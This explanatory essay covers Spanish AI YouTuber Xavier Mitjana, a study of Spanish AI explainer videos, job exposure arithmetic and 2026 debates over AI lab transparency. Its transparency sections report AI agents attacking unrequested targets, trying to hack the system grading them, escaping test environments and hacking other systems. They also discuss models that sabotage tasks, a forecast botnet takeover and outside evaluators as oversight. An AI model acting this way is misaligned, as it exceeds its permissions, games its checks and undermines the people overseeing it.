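# Xavier Mitjana on what AI means for jobs, work and society

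## Xavier Mitjana, his channel and Spanish-language AI videos

Xavier Mitjana runs a Spanish-language YouTube channel about artificial intelligence (AI) and comments in public on what AI may do to jobs and society. Spanish public radio described him as a "specialist in AI" and a *divulgador*, someone who explains a specialist subject to the general public. The description comes from RTVE's *Xavier Mitjana, especialista en IA, pide transparencia sobre los modelos*, an interview of 13 September 2026 about the openness of AI labs. AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. They publish part of what they know about a model in a system card, a document on its abilities, risks and test results.

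Mitjana describes his profession more modestly than the radio does. In *ChatGPT + Stable Diffusion*, a free guide for beginners, he introduces himself as a specialist in creating content for communication and marketing campaigns, with a passion for technology and for explaining it. He lists no research or engineering post. This suggests he is an experienced user of AI tools with a marketing background, well placed to see how the tools affect a copywriter's or designer's daily work but with no special insight into the labour market as a whole.

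The guide has no date, but ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5 when Mitjana wrote it, so it probably comes from the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In it, he promises readers that his channel will offer tutorials on new tools for creating content, material on personal branding, and a lot about AI and Stable Diffusion, an open-source program that generates pictures from written descriptions.

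His approach is practical. He sends beginners to a website where they get 200 credits for registering, sends people with a powerful graphics card to a version they can install at home, and links to a video at almost every step. On one page he shows the photographs of himself that he used to train the image generator, next to a generated image of him resembling Indiana Jones. That image is a harmless example of synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video made or altered with AI. The term also covers deepfakes, which imitate real people.

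Mitjana tells readers on the last page of the guide that some of its links are affiliate links. He says they earn him a very small commission, at no extra cost to the reader, which helps him keep the channel going. He does not mark which links are affiliate links. The guide includes Amazon links for the eight components of a computer he built to run Stable Diffusion, and a list of eight alternatives to ChatGPT, several of them commercial writing services.

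So he has had a financial interest in people taking up AI tools, which is a fairly weak reason to discount any advice he gives to learn them. He disclosed the commission, and his larger interest is probably that a channel of AI tutorials does better when more people want to learn AI. It is unknown whether he also sells courses, gives paid talks or takes sponsorship.

### The size of the channel and who watches it

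In the most recent count, from 12 August 2025, the channel had 295,000 subscribers, 19.5 million views and 328 videos, which averaged 20 minutes. The figures come from *Xavier Mitjana* (2025), a statistics page by vidIQ, a company that sells software to YouTubers. The page gave the channel's age as four years, which puts its start in about 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Those totals work out to roughly 59,000 views per video and more than a hundred hours of footage. In the four weeks before the count, the channel gained about 4,000 subscribers and half a million views, with daily views ranging from fewer than 4,000 to more than 45,000. The count is now sixteen months old, so the total is likely higher today.

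Mitjana's channel is large for its subject but not the largest. vidIQ's *Alejavi Rivera YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) put Rivera's channel, another AI channel from Spain, at 357,000 subscribers in June 2025. Rivera had opened it only in January 2023 and had published 196 videos, averaging about 109,000 views each.

There is no public breakdown of his viewers by country, so the split between Spain and Latin America is unknown outside the channel. There is a little evidence of his standing among institutions in Spain. *Formación IA* (Peña Rotella, 2024), a set of slides on the Spanish environment ministry's website from an introductory AI course for national park workers, recommended five YouTube channels, including Mitjana's main channel and his second one, XavierMitjana-Lab. One trainer's list and one radio interview do not measure influence, but they show that people looking for someone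 to explain AI to beginners in Spain have turned to him.

### How popular videos explain AI

*YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries* (Padilla, 2026) examined Spanish-language videos that answer the question "What is artificial intelligence?" In this literature, an imaginary is the set of beliefs, values and shared meanings that a society attaches to a technology. Adrián Padilla thinks imaginaries can affect regulation, because a frightened public may demand overly strict rules that deter investors, while an uncritical one may accept rules that are too lax. He focuses on YouTube because more than 88% of adults in Spain use it and nearly 53% of people there say they know little or nothing about AI.

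Padilla began with a script that searched YouTube for "Artificial Intelligence" and collected 60,603 videos published in 2023 and 2024. Removing videos in other languages left 36,662. Of these, 514 had the question of what AI is in their title, and 31 of the 514 had more than 10,000 views. He then extracted the captions of the 31 videos and sorted the content by theme, looking at the speakers' definitions of AI, their explanations of how it works, and their arguments for and against it.

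This filtering limits how far the results generalize. Videos with the question "What is AI?" in their titles are usually explainers for beginners. The third step would exclude tutorials, reports on new models and talks about the future of work, whatever the speakers said about jobs. The 31 videos are fewer than one in a thousand of the Spanish-language videos he collected.

Almost all the speakers, both amateurs and channels devoted entirely to AI, defined AI by comparing it with people, as machines that think, learn, reason and decide as a human would. Only one channel, which specialises in mathematics, avoided the comparison and defined AI as a branch of mathematics, a set of methods and algorithms. None of the speakers explained how these systems differ from human reasoning.

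Padilla thinks the habit is harmful because it can oversell what AI does and draw attention away from how it works and from the companies that profit. He suspects that many creators do not understand the technology well and repeat explanations they have heard from other YouTubers. He worked from captions and did not interview anyone, so this explanation is a guess, though it may be right.

The comparison may also not be a problem specific to YouTube. In his introduction, Padilla says engineers define AI as systems that perform tasks which typically require human intelligence, and one of the definitions he criticises in the videos is very close to that. Peña Rotella used nearly the same wording in his slides for the national parks. Padilla concedes in his conclusion that he cannot assess the accuracy of the creators' definitions, because there is no agreed definition to compare them with.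 That is hard to reconcile with his abstract, which refers to "conceptual distortions".

His complaint about technical explanation is stronger, because it concerns an omission. Some speakers mentioned machine learning, deep learning or neural networks, but they rarely explained them. One described artificial neurons as understanding information the way a human baby does, through stimuli, reinforcement and reward. Many of these videos don't explain that a neural network is in fact a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts little by little to improve the output for its examples.

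Padilla cites a 2023 survey of 684 people in Spain in which 76% agreed that AI consists of systems or machines able to make decisions, and he notes that the same idea recurs in the videos. This doesn't show that the videos shaped what the public believes, because the creators could as easily have picked up the idea from the public, or both could have picked it up from films and newspapers.

### Job loss and the machine uprising

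The speakers were more optimistic about work than YouTube's reputation would suggest. They presented AI as a revolutionary tool that raises productivity and extends what people can do. They soon turned to worries about displacement and discussed them at length, but mostly as a challenge for society to manage by finding a balance. Padilla finds that the creators even welcomed the replacement of some human labour, arguing that machines would take the repetitive tasks and leave people the creative ones.

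The creators expected job losses in work that needs a human eye but few qualifications, such as sorting items, labelling and recognising objects. When they discussed graphic design, programming or scientific research, they talked about opportunity instead. Padilla attributes this to the creators belonging to the group that adopts AI most readily and tends to see it as an opportunity. He does not test this explanation, and he does not check the creators' prediction, which was not his purpose.

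That prediction is about exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI can do or speed up. Exposure differs from the chance that the job disappears. A designer whose every task goes faster with AI is highly exposed, but she may keep her job, or her employer may need fewer designers. The speakers Padilla quotes tend to confuse exposure with the risk of job loss. They treat low-skilled work as replaceable and skilled work as something AI only assists, though the same software could replace or assist workers in both kinds of job.

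Padilla found the idea of a machine uprising in six of the 31 videos, with AI seizing nuclear weapons and deliberately destroying humanity. Some creators tied this to the "singularity", which they understood as the moment when AI becomes aware of itself. Others said that even the engineers do not fully understand what their systems learn. That claim does not depend on an uprising, but Padilla records it as part of the same dystopian story and does not examine whether it is true. He also found worries about privacy, surveillance in cities, biased training and misinformation.

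Padilla calls alarmist narratives "particularly prevalent". Six of the 31 videos, about one in five, contained a story about the end of humanity. That is a lot for introductory explainers, but the other 25 did not contain one. He gives no counts for most of the other themes, so a reader cannot tell whether job loss came up in ten videos or in thirty.

### What YouTube rewards

Padilla attributes much of this to the platform. He argues that creators must simplify the science and tell it as a story, without the editors and fact-checkers that established media employ. YouTube's software then ranks and recommends their videos, so viewers do not find them through their own interest alone. YouTube also earns money from attention and favours videos that keep people watching. Creators who depend on its payments work under the threat of losing them, so they plan titles, thumbnails and even explanations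 with the algorithm in mind. His example is a video with 1.6 million views. According to its title, AI has said why it will kill us all, and experts agree.

Creators also copy explanations that have worked for other channels, changing them slightly. Padilla thinks errors come to be accepted as common knowledge this way.

Most of this argument comes from earlier research on YouTube. His own 31 transcripts cannot confirm it, because he did not measure what the platform recommended, compare alarming videos with sober ones, or analyse images and editing. His findings also weaken it slightly. If creators profit from fear, their optimism about jobs needs another explanation, although optimism may attract viewers too. The argument also leaves out affiliate commissions, which Mitjana discloses in his guide. Creators earn these when viewers buy something, which gives them more reason to make a tool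 look useful than frightening.

Padilla calls the study preliminary and acknowledges that its sample is small and covers only one platform and one language. He describes the 31 videos as aimed primarily at audiences in Spain, but he filtered them by language, not country, so some may well come from Latin America. The material is also dated. In November 2024, near the end of the period he covers, Peña Rotella was still telling his students that AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, were a stage OpenAI expected to reach later. Creators who have seen agents at work may now disagree with the speakers of 2023 about which jobs are threatened.

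Padilla withheld the names of the channels for ethical reasons, so his study shows nothing about Mitjana, who may or may not be among the 31. A video with Mitjana's average audience would probably have passed the threshold of 10,000 views, but the sample included only videos with the right question in their titles, which tool tutorials seldom have.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a page of his old guide, where Mitjana describes GPT-3, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, as a neural network trained to understand the context of words. He also says it can help readers produce good content without spending time on editing. The verb "understand" is the kind of human comparison Padilla found everywhere. The claim about editing was too generous, because GPT-3 often produced confident-sounding falsehoods, and the written guide has no warning about them. But a few lines from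 a beginner's manual, written when the tool was new to nearly everyone, are poor evidence of how he explains AI in his videos today.

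## Jobs he sees as exposed and his advice on adapting

Mitjana's views on jobs are almost undocumented. There is no known interview or transcript in which he names a profession he expects AI to replace, gives a date for it, or repeats a lab leader's forecast about employment. RTVE's summary of his radio interview covers the speed and risks of AI but does not mention jobs. He may well have discussed the subject in some of his more than 300 published videos.

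Microsoft's *Learn with Xavier Mitjana*, a profile on the company's training site, lists four of his tutorials. Three introduce products: the free version of ChatGPT; Canvas, a ChatGPT workspace for writing and rewriting texts; and Copilot Pro, Microsoft's AI assistant for Office. The fourth, on productivity, teaches viewers to automate work by building their own tools, using no-code platforms (which let people create software without programming) and getting more out of ChatGPT, according to its description. The profile is undated, but it describes Canvas as new, and OpenAI released Canvas in October 2024.

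The productivity tutorial is the closest thing to advice on adapting that can be tied to him. His earlier beginner's guide was mostly about producing texts and pictures, while the tutorial is about handing over whole steps of a job. He probably changed what he teaches because the tools had improved, and we can't tell from this whether he also changed his mind about employment.

Microsoft also says he provides consulting and practical training to organisations, which adds to his commercial interest in people adopting AI. It also means he advises some employers, who see automation differently from employees. If an employee saves an afternoon by automating a weekly report, her employer may decide that the department needs fewer people to write reports.

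### Arnau Ramió's blunter view

Arnau Ramió, a Spanish AI explainer (*divulgador*) from Girona who also works in training, has been more direct. In *Arnau Ramió, expert en IA*, Lozano (2026) quotes him as finding it impossible to believe that AI will not eliminate jobs. He regards AI as a revolution with a profound effect on companies and the labour market, not a passing fad. His view is gloomier than that of most creators in Padilla's study, who presented job loss mainly as a challenge that society could manage. No statement on jobs by Jon Hernández, another Spanish AI explainer, was found for comparison.

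Ramió is almost certainly right, but his claim is weaker than it sounds because it is compatible with there being more jobs in 2030 than today. New technology has always eliminated some jobs, and total employment has often grown anyway. The important disagreement is over how many jobs will go, how many new ones will appear, and whether the people who lose their jobs can get the new ones.

COMeIN's *Human work and artificial intelligence*, a May 2025 article from the Open University of Catalonia, predicts that automation will reduce the demand for human work but also create new occupations. It warns that highly skilled jobs are at risk too, because AI can take over tasks such as drawing inferences and organising information. The creators Padilla studied instead expected the losses in work that needs few qualifications. The article also says earlier digital automation widened wage inequality,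 so a country could keep its total number of jobs and still have many people worse off.

### Why an exposed job may survive

An invented example illustrates the difference between exposure and job loss. Five people in an office each work 40 hours a week and spend 16 of those hours drafting texts. If AI can speed up only the drafting, the job's exposure is 40%, the share of hours spent on drafting.

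Now AI halves the drafting time, saving each worker eight hours a week. The team needs 160 hours a week instead of 200, which four people can cover. But if customers then want 25% more, the team needs 200 hours again, which takes five people. Exposure was 40% in both cases, so nobody could have used it to predict whether the fifth job would survive.

The same calculation works for any job. If AI affects a share *s* of working time and saves a fraction *r* of that time, the same output takes 1 − *sr* times the original hours. Here that is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. To keep everyone employed at the same hours, demand has to grow by 1/(1 − *sr*) − 1, which here is 25%.

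The better the tools get, the more demand must grow to keep all five workers employed. If AI drafts everything instantly, the old output takes 120 hours, or three people, so demand would have to rise by two-thirds. Time spent checking AI's work reduces the growth needed. If AI halves the drafting time but each worker spends three hours a week correcting its mistakes, the team still needs 175 hours, too many for four people without overtime.

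Whether demand grows depends a lot on price. If wages are the office's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its texts become 20% cheaper. In this simple case, customers who keep spending the same total will buy 25% more texts, which is enough work to keep the fifth job. If they buy the same number of texts and keep the savings, that job disappears. An online shop might well order many more product descriptions at the lower price, but a company that has to publish one annual report won't order a second.

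The fifth worker's job can also disappear without a dismissal if the office doesn't replace somebody who retires. Nobody in the office then loses a job to AI, but a young person who would have been hired is still looking for work.

### Employment in Catalonia

The evidence on jobs in Catalonia is thin and mixed. CTESC, the Catalan government's advisory council on labour and economic affairs, published remarks by Maria Galindo, the government's secretary for digital policy. She said that employment in information and communication technology grew by 20% in 2024, far more than in the economy as a whole. Programmers were already among the heaviest users of AI, so this is an example of exposed work that expanded. The figure doesn't show that AI created the jobs, and it could hide a fall in junior hiring. It also predates most of the AI agents that now write software largely by themselves.

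Galindo also expected the effects of AI to quadruple by 2030. That forecast would be hard to test, since "effects" could mean jobs lost, jobs created or hours saved.

By May 2026 the news about jobs was worse. In Ara's *As of today, AI is a tool for humans* (2026), an economist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona pointed to slower job growth in Spain's official labour force survey and to collective layoffs announced by Nissan, Nestlé and the media company Mediapro. The economist was certain that geopolitics was one cause, because the war with Iran and the blocking of the Strait of Hormuz were raising inflation and hurting growth, and mentioned generative AI only as a background factor. It would be a mistake to count those layoffs as AI losses merely because they happened while AI was spreading.

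None of this evidence isolates the effect of AI. A better study would compare similar companies or occupations before and after some of them adopted it. Most of Mitjana's audience presumably lives in Spain and Latin America, but no figures were found for junior hiring in Spain or employment across Latin America.

### Whether learning the tools protects a worker

Learning to use AI is probably good advice for someone who already has a job. If the office in the example has to choose four of its five people, the one who still drafts everything by hand is in the weakest position. But once all five have taken the same course, none has an advantage over the others. Their new skills also let four people do the work of five, so the office needs only four if demand stays flat.

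Freelancers are in a slightly different position, and they are relevant because Mitjana comes from marketing and has taught people to make content. A freelance copywriter who saves eight hours a week with AI can take on 25% more work and keep the extra income, as long as her clients pay the old rates. If they learn how fast she now works and cut her rates by 20%, she does 25% more work in the same 40 hours for the income she had before. Freelancers who learn to use AI early therefore earn more from it than those who learn late, though late learners may lose their clients altogether if they don't learn at all.

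The advice helps beginners least. If employers respond to AI by not replacing people who retire, as the invented office might, the newcomers they would have hired have no job in which to use their new skills. Knowing the tools may help an applicant get a vacant job, but it doesn't create more vacancies. The advice could even hurt beginners as a group, because an experienced colleague with AI can now do alone the routine drafting that junior staff often do. Beginners still have reason to learn the tools, since an applicant who can't use them is likely to do even worse.

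Skills tied to one product also become outdated quickly. Canvas was new when Mitjana's tutorial was added to the Microsoft page, and an AI agent can now build many of the small automations people used to assemble on no-code platforms. Knowledge of the work itself should last longer. In the invented office, drafting falls from 40% of the hours to 25% once AI halves the time it takes, so most of a worker's value comes from the other tasks, such as finding out what the client needs and noticing when a draft is wrong. Agents may take over some of those too, but a worker who can do them has more to offer an employer than one who has only learned to prompt.

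## Lab transparency, misinformation and synthetic media

Mitjana's clearest recorded opinion about AI's wider effects is that labs should be transparent about their models. He gave it on 13 September 2026 on *14 horas fin de semana*, a weekend programme of Radio Nacional de España. There is no known transcript, but RTVE, the station's parent company, published a summary. In its one direct quotation, he said the technology "is evolving very, very fast and could potentially carry risks". The rest is paraphrase, including his request for transparency and his insistence that if the labs don't show what they have, people can only trust their opinion. RTVE does not specify which disclosures he wants.

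### The calls to slow down

According to RTVE, the interview followed statements by the leaders of AI companies about the need to put the brakes on development. RTVE doesn't name the leaders, but the timing suggests it meant four statements that Berkowitz (2026) lists in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay at four in the afternoon, Spanish time, the day before the interview. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed next, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at one in the morning, Spanish time, on the day of the interview.

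Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies to improve their models more slowly, not to stop training them. He argued that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI now helps build its successors. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also alarmed him. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

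Four days before the interview, the Spanish news outlet 3CatInfo had covered the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who warned that AI could kill us by the end of the decade (*Dimiteix un enginyer d'Anthropic*, 2026). Coxon was an employee, not one of the leaders RTVE meant.

Mitjana's quoted words are much milder than Coxon's or Amodei's, and milder than the stories of machine uprising in some of the videos Padilla studied. Mitjana said only that risks are possible, and the Hugging Face incident is enough to support that.

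### Whether people could only trust the labs

A warning is weak evidence if the speaker would have given it anyway. Suppose a listener thinks Amodei was 80% likely to publish his essay if the danger is real, and 40% likely if it isn't. The essay should then double her odds that the danger is real. If she thinks he was 80% likely to publish it in both cases, because it also serves his company, the essay shouldn't change her odds.

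Some critics thought it did serve his company. In Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026), the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case for stopping open source and concentrating power with Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to shape the rules in their own favour.

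The agreement among the four leaders counts for less than it seems to, because Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres and all four companies faced American legislators who wanted a crackdown. But some of the leaders gave up more than publicity alone would have required. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do, although a company can have other reasons to postpone that. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

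Taken literally, Mitjana's claim was too strong, because people also had more than opinions to go on. Anthropic's reports on its models already ran to hundreds of pages. Amodei links to a redacted risk report from August, to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, into the Hugging Face incident, and to Anthropic's account of less severe incidents of its own. Anyone could read these on the day of the interview.

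But much of this evidence came from the companies themselves. Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Brittney Ball, who grades AI companies on their documentation, points out that a long report isn't necessarily complete. A lab could leave the one test that went badly out of a 300-page report, and readers would have no way to know.

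How far people depend on the labs also varies with the claim. Everyone can partly see the speed Mitjana mentioned. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, writes that models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now produce most of the code at the big AI labs. Anyone can ask a chatbot for a program and see that chatbots have improved, but the figure for how much of a lab's code they write comes from the lab itself. Amodei's forecast about the botnet is even harder to check, because it depends on how quickly unreleased models are improving, and here Mitjana is mostly right.

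### Test results, evaluators and weights

When a lab publishes test results in enough detail, outsiders can check its reasoning. Suppose it reports that a model never sabotaged its work in 300 trials. A model that sabotages 1% of its tasks would still show no sabotage in 300 trials about one time in twenty. If that model did 100,000 tasks a day, it would sabotage about 1,000 of them. The clean result is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, and readers can work this out only because the lab gave the number of trials. Outsiders can also repeat many tests on a model that is already on sale, but they can't find out about a test the lab never mentioned.

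Evaluators working inside the company can look for what it left out. Amodei wants every leading lab to give a team such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside staff. Anthropic committed to this at once, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent. Altman promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. The essay that probably prompted Mitjana's interview therefore partly answered his complaint, though it is unknown whether he discussed that answer.

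Embedding outside evaluators in a lab is only a partial answer, because most people would still be trusting an opinion, though no longer the lab's. How much better that is depends on the terms, especially who pays the evaluators and whether they may publish without the company's approval. A bank can't dismiss a government supervisor who finds something awkward, whereas Anthropic let its evaluators in voluntarily. In September Berkowitz wondered whether the labs agreed on what such oversight meant. By November the evaluators had started work at Anthropic, according to Amodei (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he reported this, also outlines legislation that would cover embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits.

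A lab can also release a model's weights, the numbers that make up its neural network. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without the lab's permission. Researchers could then try tests the lab never thought of, study the model's internal workings and publish whatever they found. But the weights contain no record of incidents during training or of what the lab plans to build next.

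None of these disclosures would settle whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year. Scores from successive models would show a trend in hacking ability, and evaluators could check whether the newest unreleased model continues it. A university with the weights could run a swarm on a closed network, but only with an existing model, and the forecast is about models nobody has built yet. Even after full disclosure, people would have to rely on somebody's judgement, though they could compare the judgements of several experts who had seen the same evidence.

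### Disclosures that could help misuse

Cristian Canton, who leads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre and used to be a head of AI at Meta, thinks the talk of AI killing everyone was premature. He told del Castillo (2026), in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions.

If Canton is right, releasing weights is the most dangerous form of openness. Users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the lab can't take back the copies. Both problems matter more for stronger models, so the objection to releasing weights is most serious for the unreleased models that outsiders know least about.

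The objection is much weaker when applied to publishing results. A lab can report that a model broke out of its test environment in three of 500 trials and withhold the instructions that made it do so. The instructions would help a criminal, but the number alone is almost useless to him. However, readers of Anthropic's redacted August risk report can't tell whether the company removed dangerous details or embarrassing ones. Evaluators who have seen the full text could vouch for the cuts, which is a good reason to have both published reports and evaluators with inside access.

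Competition with China gives the labs another reason for secrecy. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Publishing training methods would shrink that lead and leave less time for safety work. This is a fair reason to protect the methods, but a lab could use it to withhold nearly anything, including failure rates and incident reports that would do little to help a rival build a better model.

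### Unreleased models and the European Commission

Ten weeks after the interview, on 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

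This report supports Mitjana better than anything known in September. Labs usually publish a system card when they release a model, so outsiders know least about the unreleased models that worry employees most. The employees' fears are also opinions, though staff have less commercial reason than a chief executive to exaggerate the danger of their employer's product. Some of the models may also be newer than the interview.

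Transparency alone would not solve this. If a lab published an alarming result and released the model anyway, the public would be better informed but no safer. According to The Decoder, Amodei had already concluded in June that the state transparency laws Anthropic had supported, such as California's SB 53, were no longer enough. He called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model, much as the American aviation authority inspects aircraft before they enter service.

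The European Union already has something close to this. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. When Mitjana spoke, the Commission had held them for only six weeks. It could check some of what the labs said, but his listeners would benefit only if it published its findings or acted on them.

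It is less clear whether the Commission can examine models before their release. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts the labs' internal testing beyond the law's reach (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). That view may soon be tested. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These disclosures gave regulators something to act on, but other labs may conclude that it is safer to disclose less, unless the law requires them to report such incidents.

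### Misinformation and deepfakes

There is no known statement by Mitjana on misinformation, deepfakes or other synthetic media, though he may have discussed them in his videos.
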